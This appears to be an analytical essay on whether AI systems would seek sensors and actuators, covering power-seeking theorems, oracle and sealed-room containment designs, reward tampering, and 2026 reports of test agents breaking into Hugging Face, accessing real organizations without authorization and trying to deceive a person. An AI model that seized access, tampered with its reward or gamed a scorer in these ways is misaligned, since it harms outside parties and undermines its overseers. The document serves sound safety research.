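The choice is reversible if the grower will offer the same connection tomorrow. Staying unconnected today then rules nothing out, and a perfectly patient agent loses nothing by waiting. The agent still ends up with the heater for three quarters of reward functions, but the theorem does not establish when. Turner and colleagues stress that their main theorem concerns where patient agents end up, not the route they take.

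More POWER doesn't always make an action the better choice, either. In one of their examples, an action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and its rival to a state with 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The first action opens up three outcomes, but its rival reaches two of them more directly. A program that can already achieve most of its possible objectives through the grower is in a similar position. Acquiring a robot would increase its POWER but waste time for most of those objectives.

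An agent may also be unable to use the options it has. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between two branches with an astronomical number of possible actions. One branch leads to two outcomes that are easy to find, and the other leads to three, two of which each require one exact action. The second branch has more POWER, but an agent that has explored at random will almost certainly know of only one outcome there. Similarly, a robot arm adds only theoretical options for a program that can't operate it.

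### Agents that are not optimal

No real system follows an optimal policy in a complicated environment. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) therefore replaces optimality with a much weaker condition. A decision procedure is *retargetable* if changing some parameter, such as the reward used in training, can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. If each parameter setting that leads to the smaller set has several rearranged counterparts that lead to the larger one, the procedure chooses the larger set for most settings.

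For example, an agent that chooses optimally 90 percent of the time and otherwise flips a coin would acquire the heater in the greenhouse in 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 72.5 percent of cases, only slightly less than the 75 percent for an agent that always chooses optimally. The result doesn't cover a program that prints the same advice whatever its reward function, because it isn't retargetable.

This still describes a collection of possible agents, not any one of them. In an online discussion of the theorems, Jannes Elstner pointed out that the parameter belongs to the training procedure rather than the agent. Elstner conceded that Turner's work shows only what happens when one selects from such a collection, and suggested that Victoria Krakovna's work comes closer to predictions about particular agents.

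*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Krakovna and Janos Kramar, starts from the fact that many goals can fit the same training record equally well because they differ only in situations that didn't come up in training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the trained agent learns one of these goals and then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid doing so. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

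The greenhouse program's training could leave a similar gap. If the program trained only on written advice and never had controls, its training would determine how it ranks messages but might not determine how it ranks temperatures. Offering it control of the heater would then test whatever preferences the training left open. How much we can predict about the result depends on the probability of each goal that fits its training, which can't be determined from the training record alone.

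### Do rearranged rewards tell us anything?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) bases an objection on the fact that nobody designs an AI system by shuffling rewards at random. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who robs old ladies, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime, but it does not make him more likely to commit one.

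Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they thought it might be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The objection is convincing about robbery, where almost any decent upbringing would lead a person to rank the extra options last. It is less convincing about the heater, because an interface opens up good outcomes as well as bad ones, and the objective a careful designer would choose, healthy plants, is easier to achieve with one. Good training might well produce a program that never connects itself without permission, but the heater would still be useful to that program.

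Thorstad's other main objection is to the counting itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, so by Turner's theorem most reward functions favor entering it. If that is right, designers could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that the different kinds of sheep-counting are much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to behavior, and the original argument about shutdown has the same weakness.

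Dreamland is contrived, but a disembodied system has something very similar. A program with no actuators can still print proofs, poems and the digits of pi. If each of these counts as a separate lasting outcome with its own reward, far more outcomes are available without the interface than with it. The last row of the table then applies, and most reward functions would favor staying unconnected.

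The count is different for a physical objective. If the program's reward depends only on the greenhouse, all the poems that leave the greenhouse cold count as one outcome, and the heater adds three more. So the theorems support a claim about physical objectives, once someone has specified which physical differences matter. They don't show that most *conceivable* objectives favor acquiring an interface, because that share depends on how finely one divides the outcomes.

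The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also began with randomly selected desires and reached more modest conclusions. Using ordinary expected utility theory, he found that an imaginary superintelligence called Sia would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep her present desires intact, or give her more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources as such.

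One could reply that money and computers count as resources *because* they give their owner more choices later, so a model in which acquiring them adds no later choices leaves out the reason anyone wants them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model has the opposite problem, since resources in it can only add options. An interface usually gives more choices later, so Gallow's third bias favors acquiring one. But his first bias can count against it, because using a new actuator in an unpredictable world may leave more to chance. When a commenter asked Gallow about a decision in which these biases conflicted, he replied that he had no idea which would outweigh the other.

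He thought critics of his results should challenge his probability distribution over Sia's desires, but he asked them to say which distribution they would use instead. That is a fair demand, because "most objectives" has no meaning without a distribution over objectives.

Tarsney defends part of the thesis against both philosophers. He drops the reinforcement-learning setup and lets the agent have any utility function over final outcomes. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he assumes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it, and that no utility function is ruled out beforehand. He then finds that power, on several definitions, is a convergent instrumental goal to some degree.

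Tarsney also proves that no such notion of power can rank all of an agent's options. A robot arm and a bank account may each make possible some things that the other doesn't, in which case predicting the agent's choice requires knowing its objective. He expects the thesis to predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an option that puts every outcome within reach is at least as good as any other for every objective. A program choosing between a thermometer and a heater has no option close to that.

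### From useful to pursued

Even if an interface would help with most physical objectives, an agent might not pursue it. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often treat as one: that power would help achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue power, and, the strongest, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

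In the formal models, an aversion to connecting without permission is part of the utility function. It works like the cost *c* in the heater example, where a moderate cost reduced a three-quarters majority to an even split. An agent with a strong enough aversion would leave the heater alone, and no theorem in this literature implies otherwise. Whether real systems have such aversions is an empirical question.

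Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's version of the argument also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Whether acquiring the heater promotes the objective of healthy plants, for example, depends on which alternative one compares it with. Acquiring it makes healthy plants more likely than doing nothing would, but perhaps no more likely than asking the grower to turn it on.

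An earlier paper, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), criticizes the leap to catastrophe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say explicitly that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Gallow argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to deal with. A program that got rid of its grower would lose everything else the grower could do for it.

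Thorstad objects to the region model because it starts with an agent that gives humanity's region little or no weight. In the model, designers could instead give that region a large weight, and the agent would then move resources *into* it. But this might not help the people who live there. In the Bit Universe, an agent that values a region still burns cells there or sets them to 1, and leaves at most one 0. The region's inhabitants get a region full of 1s and Xs whether or not they want one. The hard part is giving the agent the right idea of what is good for the region, and a large weight doesn't do that.

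Thorstad replies that advanced systems may understand human values well enough to avoid such mistakes. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognize a terrible plan, but weaker evidence of what it would do, and it has little bearing on plans as innocuous as connecting to a heater.

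These objections do not settle the question of catastrophe, but acquiring an interface requires much less than causing a catastrophe. For example, an agent can request a thermometer without disempowering anyone. For an agent to seek an interface, it is enough that the interface is useful, does not take too many resources to obtain, and can be obtained by means the agent is willing to use.

As with a single agent, it also matters whether the objective lasts. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. On their account, it requires only that an agent take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so from then on it isn't failing to take the means to any of its goals. It therefore never makes the mistake assumed in the usual argument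 for goal preservation.

A defender of goal preservation can answer that the mistake comes earlier. Omohundro's chess robot would resist a change that made it value checkers too, because it judges the change by its current goal, chess. The timing problem is more serious for agents that only pursue whatever goals they have at the moment, without evaluating future goal changes this way.

The power-seeking theorems assume a fixed reward function, so they don't depend on who is right about this. But they apply to a real system only while its objective stays the same.

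## Which objectives give a system no reason to reach into the physical world?

The power-seeking theorems suggest that acquiring an interface is useful to a system whose objective depends on the physical world, but they show much less about systems with other objectives. Four programs with different objectives could run on the same laptop in a greenhouse and print similar advice, yet differ in what they would gain from a thermometer and a heater.

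| What fulfilment depends on | Greenhouse version | What an interface could add |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world | Healthy plants in the morning | A thermometer and controls raise the expected value from 0.2 to 1 |
| An abstract result | A proof that no shorter watering schedule exists | Nothing directly, but more hardware may find the proof sooner |
| The system's output within one session | The wording of tonight's advice | Nothing, if no outside event can change the score |
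| A reward signal | A 1 stored in the computer's memory | Control over whatever puts the 1 there |

The table sorts systems by their actual objectives, whether or not their designers intended them. A program that pursues a reward signal has a physical objective rather than one about its output, because a reward stored as a 1 is an electrical state of a chip.

### Proving a theorem

The Riemann hypothesis is a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and its truth doesn't depend on the state of anything in the physical world. In a scenario usually credited to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, an AI system destroys the world in order to prove it. In the version in *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, the system turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware and exterminates humanity along the way. (The attribution to Minsky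 is uncertain.)

The incentive behind this extreme outcome is ordinary. Finding a proof takes chips, electricity and time, and more chips may shorten the search. To get them, the program needs actuators, such as a bank account, a login or a person willing to plug in another server. It has less use for sensors, because a temperature reading doesn't help with prime numbers unless it comes from the server room, where it can help keep the hardware running.

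A deadline meant to weaken this incentive can strengthen it. Suppose each server has a 10 percent chance of finding the proof on any given day, whatever happened before. One server running for 30 days succeeds 96 percent of the time, so nine more servers can add only 4 percentage points. With a deadline of one day, one server succeeds 10 percent of the time and ten servers succeed 65 percent of the time, so the extra servers are worth far more. A tighter deadline removes the incentive only if the new hardware can't arrive in time, and renting a server online takes minutes. The servers may also keep running after the deadline, whether or not anyone still wants the proof.

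If the program had no deadline and no preference for an early proof, a single server would be enough, because it would find the proof eventually. The program would have a reason to keep that server running, but no reason to get a second one.

Designers could also cap the score, so that one proof earns full marks and further proofs add nothing. But an agent that maximizes expected utility still gains from making success more certain. If its proof has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error, more hardware for checking could raise its expected score by up to 0.1 percent of full marks. The designers could instead tell the program to accept any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success. Running one server for a month and taking over a data center would both qualify, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the modest plan.

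A penalty for using resources does distinguish between those plans. In the one-day example, a second server adds 0.09 to the chance of success, a third adds 0.081, a fourth adds 0.073 and a fifth adds 0.066. If the objective subtracts 0.07 for each server, the program stops at four. A penalty also works well with a sufficient score, since even a tiny penalty outweighs a remaining gain of 0.001.

It is hard to decide what to penalize. A penalty for each rented server doesn't cover stealing a server or persuading a mathematician to do the work. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists a related problem from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: a system's definition of "resources", or of staying inside its box, can change as it learns more about the world.

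### Oracles

An *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) analyzes ways of controlling an oracle and finds considerable challenges even in this narrow approach. The main one is that an answer is an actuator if anyone acts on it. A sufficiently skilled oracle might gain more control through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, or give answers whose side effects lead to its release.

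Whether an oracle would have a reason to reach into the physical world depends on its objective, and restricting it to answering questions does not determine that objective. An oracle whose objective is healthy plants would choose its answers for their effect on the plants, and might well advise the grower to connect it to the heater.

Rewarding an oracle only for correct forecasts can still give it a reason to act on the physical world. Suppose it has to forecast whether a greenhouse will be too cold in the morning, and it scores 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. If blind guessing scores 0.5 on average, either a thermometer or control of the heater could raise that to 1. Without a thermometer, the oracle could leave the heater on all night, forecast "not too cold" and be right every time, even on nights when the plants overheat. Bostrom raised the general form of this problem,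 along with the possibility that an oracle would steer its users towards easy questions.

He also suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. This should catch an oracle with an unusual agenda. It protects less well against a motive they all share, and each of these forecasters would score better if it controlled the heater.

### A sealed room

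*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) restricts the system's objective as well as its interfaces. The proposed design, BoMAI (for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door before then, the episode ends before the door opens, and all remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

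BoMAI maximizes its reward for the current episode and gives no weight to later episodes. Its text can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the operator has already entered all of the episode's rewards. In terms of the influence diagrams described earlier, BoMAI therefore has no instrumental control incentive over anything outside the room.

That is how the setup works, but BoMAI has to learn this, and it could learn something false. It might hypothesize that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, rather than the number the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later changes the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit every past episode equally well.

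Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalizing models that need more working memory to predict an episode's observations and rewards. BoMAI multiplies a model's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for every extra cell of memory the model uses. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens, whereas a model in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of those events too.

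"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" calls a model *benign* if, in that model, an episode's rewards don't depend on any outside event that BoMAI's actions in the same episode helped cause. Its safety theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. The paper also proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who chooses its actions in some episodes, so its lack of ambition doesn't come from incompetence.

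The assumptions are demanding:

- The true environment must be among the models BoMAI considers. This makes the set of models so enormous that no computer could run the algorithm.
- Every model that is accurate enough but not benign must need more memory than the true one.
- Nobody may tamper with the computer, and no information may leak from the room.

To support the assumption about memory, the researchers looked at learning programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard and found that the programs for larger environments used more memory. This makes the assumption plausible but is far from showing that it holds for every accurate model.

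The theorem also doesn't cover BoMAI's early episodes. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is reasonable, since the mentor could demonstrate the rule repeatedly, but the argument is informal. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the paper, still has only informal claims about this period.

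The design's drawback is that it can't reward advice for its results. In the greenhouse example, the operator has to enter the reward before leaving the room, so the reward can't depend on how the plants look in the morning. BoMAI therefore has an incentive to print convincing advice, but it has an incentive to print good advice only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues suggest using later episodes to ask for the best argument against an earlier proposal, so that the operators gradually become better judges.

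"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" also raises the risk of blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. The paper's answer is that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. That protects an operator who recognizes a threat, but not one who goes home with a faulty heater design and builds it. BoMAI would have had no incentive to cause the resulting fire or to prevent it.

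### Tools and predictors

Another approach is to build a system that doesn't pursue an objective at all. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system a "tool" and used Google Maps as his example. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. In Karnofsky's account, an agent and a tool both calculate which action would do best by some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool displays it with an explanation. Google Maps doesn't optimize for how often drivers follow its routes, so it has no reason to trick them.

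*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on a discussion forum, points out that when someone asks a tool for the best plan, the tool itself is one of the resources the plan can use. In the greenhouse, direct control works better than relying on a grower who sometimes ignores instructions, so an honest tool would recommend connecting itself to the thermometer and the heater. The tool gains nothing from being connected, but if the grower agrees, the greenhouse ends up with the same wiring as if the tool did.

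A tool that answers hard questions may need to search and plan internally, and Branwen argues that this planning could lead the tool to find and carry out dangerous strategies. He also worries that people stop checking the answers of a tool that is usually right, and that a summary of a plan can leave out the plan's main drawback.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose *Scientist AI*, a predictor with no goals of its own. It would develop theories to explain data and use them to estimate how likely different answers to a question are. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

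Such a predictor differs from the oracle that left the heater on, which chose both its forecast and the heater setting to get the best score. A pure predictor computes the probability of a cold greenhouse from its data and reports the result, whatever effect the report will have. If it reports 50 percent, the heater has no bearing on whether the predictor computed that figure correctly.

The hard part is ensuring that training produces such a predictor. Rewarding accurate forecasts could also produce a system that makes its forecasts come true, if it can ever influence the outcomes during training. Bengio and colleagues outline strategies to guard against agentic behavior that emerges unexpectedly. They also doubt that training a system to imitate people is a safe alternative, since people are agents and the system may copy their undesirable behavior too.

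### When the objective is the reward itself

Most reinforcement learning takes place outside sealed rooms, where the reward signal can restore the incentive to act on the physical world that an output-only objective removes. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) note in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a reward is supposed to tell an agent that something about the world is satisfactory, but the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that the sending of the reward was itself what satisfied people, and no observation can refute that.

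Suppose the grower inspects the plants every morning and types 1 if they are healthy and 0 if they aren't. The program could infer that its reward depends on the health of the plants or on the number that the grower types. Every past morning fits both explanations. If someone types 1 when the plants are dead, the first explanation predicts a reward of 0 and the second predicts 1, and the program receives 1. A program that acts on the second explanation has a reason to get control of the keyboard, and then to keep the grower from taking it back.

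This program has no lasting use for the heater. It still needs actuators to reach the keyboard, and it needs continued electricity and protection to keep the 1s coming. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, an article about the paper, describes the extreme version, in which a sufficiently advanced agent outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none for growing food. That outcome requires an agent that can win such a contest, but an agent has a reason to interfere with the keyboard even if it can't.

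*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues) examines when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward process, and describes design principles that avoid this. One principle, explained in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter), is for the agent to judge every possible future by its current reward function. If that function rewards healthy plants, the agent has no reason to rewrite it to reward dead ones, just as Omohundro's chess robot has no reason to learn to value checkers.

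But an agent whose current reward function rewards healthy plants again has a reason to acquire the heater. The principle protects the objective from tampering, but a physical objective still gives the agent the ordinary reasons to acquire sensors and actuators. A separate problem is that the principle doesn't stop an agent from fooling its own sensors, for example by holding a lamp to the thermometer.

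### When is an attempt worth the risk?

An agent that would benefit from an interface must also consider what happens if its attempt to get one fails. Suppose the greenhouse program, which has an expected value of 0.2 with no interface, can try to gain both the thermometer and the controls. The attempt lowers its payoff by *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and success is worth 1.

If the grower removes the program after a failed attempt, failure is worth 0. The attempt's expected value is then *p* − *c*, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than 0.2 + *c*. If failure leaves the program as it was, the expected value is *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) − *c*, and the attempt is worthwhile if 0.8*p* is greater than *c*. If the program's score depends only on the text of its advice, success adds nothing and the attempt is never worthwhile. The table gives the required probability of success when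 *c* is 0.05.

| The program's situation | Failure leads to removal | Failure changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy plants, no interface (0.2) | Above 25 percent | Above 6.25 percent |
| Healthy plants, a grower who follows 80 percent of its instructions (0.84) | Above 89 percent | Above 31.25 percent |
| Only the text counts | Never pays | Never pays |

A program that already has a fairly reliable helper would need to be almost certain of success before risking removal. It might still make a polite request, because it would lose little if refused. The threat of removal deters the program only if it expects the grower to notice the attempt and follow through, and if its objective gives it something to lose.

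If a program's objective covers only its text, and trying to acquire a sensor or actuator takes nothing away from that text, the objective gives the program no reason to try and no reason to refrain. The program might still try because of some habit left over from training, so an objective that gives it a reason to refrain is a stronger guarantee.

### Which case fits language-model agents?

Today's language-model agents are hard to place in these categories, partly because their training involves one kind of objective and their use may involve another. Developers first train a model to predict text, much of it written by people. They then use reinforcement learning, in which people or programs score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may have learned to pursue the score, or the things that usually produced a high score, or it may have learned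 nothing that counts as an objective.

An ordinary deployed model isn't collecting a reward as it works, so it isn't obvious that it would try to seize one. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses whether such systems optimize reward and whether models "get reward" at all. The Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argument doesn't apply directly to a model if reward only shapes its habits. The argument is stronger if training has produced a model that plans around how people will score it, even when nobody is scoring.

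The text-only case has some merit as a description of chatbots. Their developers score responses one conversation at a time, and many conversations start without any memory of earlier ones. A model that has learned only to write responses that people rate highly would have no reason to control a physical device such as a heater. It would resemble BoMAI without the sealed room, but BoMAI's theorem would not apply to it, because nothing guarantees that the model learned an objective limited to the current conversation.

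That description fits agents that use tools less well, because developers can score them on whether the code passes its tests or the file ends up in the right place, which rewards changes outside the text. Users also supply objectives. Someone who tells an agent to keep the plants healthy overnight has given it a physical objective, and an agent that carries out the instruction competently will act as if it had that objective, however its developers scored it.

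*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven. Even training only on text prediction may teach some of this drive. Branwen had thought the danger from tools was mostly theoretical, but took it more seriously after seeing how well the language model GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

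We can probably best describe an agent in the middle of a task, then, as having a temporary physical objective. For such an agent, *c* is usually low when it asks for access, while an aversion to acting without permission, if training has produced one, would raise *c* for a break-in. It is much less clear whether the agent pursues anything that outlasts the task, and so whether it has any reason to acquire an interface for later use.

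### The owner's reasons

A system with no reason to acquire an interface may still get one if its owner has a reason to provide it. Even if the greenhouse program's objective covers only its text, an owner who cares about the plants gains 0.16 by letting it replace the grower who follows 80 percent of its instructions. The owner also no longer needs someone to get up at midnight to do the work.

The first of Branwen's two arguments that confined tools are unstable is that human approval slows them down. As a program gets faster, the person who approves its decisions accounts for a growing share of the delay. If a human overseer takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, a faster program can at most halve that time. The overseer may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By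 about 2007, Branwen writes, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including misclicks, that a program could exploit.

Branwen's second argument is that systems that can act also learn better. A data set of random robot-arm movements might not contain a single successful grip, whereas a system that controls the arm can try a movement, see what happens and improve on it. AlphaGo first learned to predict human Go moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Branwen also uses the earlier argument, which he calls a trivial proof, that an agent can do at least as well as a tool because it can always restrict itself to giving advice. He acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

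The second argument is less convincing as a reason to connect a particular system to physical equipment. AlphaGo played against itself on computers and needed no robot arm to move the stones. A language model can also learn a great deal from text and simulations. The economic argument doesn't depend on what the system learns, because an owner who wants the valve turned benefits from a system that can turn it, even if the system learns nothing.

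Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the economics would favor tools for narrow domains over general-purpose agents. Branwen allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Hardware standards are also beginning to make it easier to connect AI systems to physical devices.

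An owner who connects the heater to the program may end up changing the program's objective too. At first, the owner could keep scoring the text and have the heater carry out the advice. But once the program runs the heater, the state of the plants in the morning is an obvious thing to score, and it reflects what the owner wants better than the wording of the advice does. A program that learns from those scores to pursue healthy plants has its own reason to seek a more accurate thermometer.

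## Have AI systems sought access that nobody gave them?

An owner who connects a program to a heater has given it access, so the connection is not evidence that the program would have sought access itself. A case is evidence that a system sought access only if it meets three conditions: no person gave the system the access or asked it to get it, the system obtained the access or tried to, and the access served the system's task or the system had some reason to think it would.

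Suppose a greenhouse program with only an internet connection logs in to a neighbor's weather station. If the grower had told it to get readings wherever it could, it was following instructions. If it meant to log in to the grower's own account and mixed up the addresses, it made a mistake. If it had only mentioned that the neighbor owns a weather station, without trying to log in, it would have made no attempt. The condition about serving the task is the hardest to check, because it concerns why the system acted. To check it, researchers either read the reasoning that a system writes down as it works, or compare runs in which the access would help with runs in which it wouldn't.

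A system can meet the conditions without knowing that the access is off limits. A program that wrongly believes the neighbor has agreed still acts on its own initiative, but its behavior is much weaker evidence of what it would do against someone's wishes.

### Controlled tests

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues asked in "Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer" whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. (The title refers to a thought experiment about an AI system that turns everything within reach into paperclips.) Other researchers have since used InstrumentalEval, the test suite from that paper, on newer models, and the answer seems to depend on when in training a model is tested. In "Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR," Alparslan (2026) ran it on versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think saved at different points in training. The rate of instrumental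 behavior was 25 percent before reinforcement learning, 46 percent about 200 steps into it, and 12 percent at the end.

These percentages cover deception and resistance to oversight as well as access-seeking, and Alparslan warns that the judges who scored the answers agreed only moderately.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models seek access they weren't given. The researchers put seven models in charge of a Linux computer inside a sealed test environment and gave them tasks that they could complete with the permissions they had, although more might have helped. For example, a model that had to create an account for an auditor could also give itself unrestricted access to the machine. Each model worked through a sequence of ten tasks ten times under each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all.

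An AI judge flagged 51 of these tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed about 40 of them. The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok-4 Fast to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no other model above 1.54 percent. The Gemini figure is probably too high, because that model often finished a task, saw the name of the next one in the queue, guessed what it involved and started on it, which looks more like confusion than power-seeking. The judge may also have missed some real cases, because the researchers had tuned it to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where this is standard practice.

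They also ran a check in which they explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire more privileges and to persist when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 runs, so an inability to recognize blatant cases doesn't explain the low rates elsewhere. These runs aren't evidence that the model sought access on its own, since it had been told to do so.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests whether a model takes extra access *because* it is useful, which neither of the previous studies can show. Each of its seven tasks has a permitted route and a shortcut, and comes in eight versions that change one thing at a time, such as whether the rules allow the shortcut or whether it helps. Two of the tasks are directly about access. In one, an agent short of cloud credits can take another team's without the required approval. In the other, an agent with a deadline can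 submit its job under a more privileged account than the one assigned to it. The other five involve actions such as switching off shutdown controls or leaving hidden notes for later sessions.

Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Blocking the permitted route had by far the largest effect, raising the count from 4 runs in 210 to 37 in 210. When that route was blocked and 500 credits were still missing, GLM-5.1 took them from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

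### The incidents of 2026

Three organizations reported that AI agents had targeted real systems or people in 2026. All of the incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, in which agents are told to break into something, so they matter here only if the agents targeted anything outside the assignment.

In July, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, and they sometimes took a while to notice these agents' errors.

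Each of OpenAI's agents had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret strings without doing the task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings.

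Most of the agents sought a kind of sensor from Hugging Face, one that would tell them how the scorer worked. METR had an AI classifier examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The classifier found interest in the scorer in 97 of them, interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure in 66. METR did not inspect these classifications in detail. Information about the scorer would have been valuable because OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents feared. An agent that learned this could have passed by submitting the string it already had.

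This case meets all three conditions. Many agents also acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. METR found that such doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed the attack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they didn't need to break out. For most of each run, they took the real systems for part of the exercise. In one run, the model Mythos 5 needed a phone number to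 register for a service and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. It failed, and then found a free way around the requirement. This is a clear case of a model pursuing instrumental goals, and it went no further than the task required.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported the third case in August. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, most of them in one sustained effort by a single agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, but they used it to seek things that nobody had granted them, including other people's cooperation. In the most serious instance, an agent tried to deceive a person into approving malicious code, and the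 person refused. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing firm had announced further cases the same day.

None of these reports gives a rate for ordinary use. AISI's share of affected runs is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, but they measured different things. AISI counted every unsanctioned action in one hard exercise with open internet access, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organizations across a large collection of tests.

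### Physical sensors and actuators

None of these tests or incident reports describes a system that sought a physical sensor or actuator without prompting. The agents sought access to computers, data and accounts and, in AISI's case, to people.

| Report | What people had given the agents | Digital access sought | Human access sought | Physical access sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, on OpenAI's agents | Isolated test machines with a way to install software | Private data, credentials, other people's computers | One agent proposed emailing a stranger, and another vetoed it | None |
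| Anthropic | An internet connection, by mistake | The systems of three organizations, an email account, a phone number | None reported | None |
| AISI | An internet connection, on purpose | Changes to other people's software | Approval and cooperation from real people | None |

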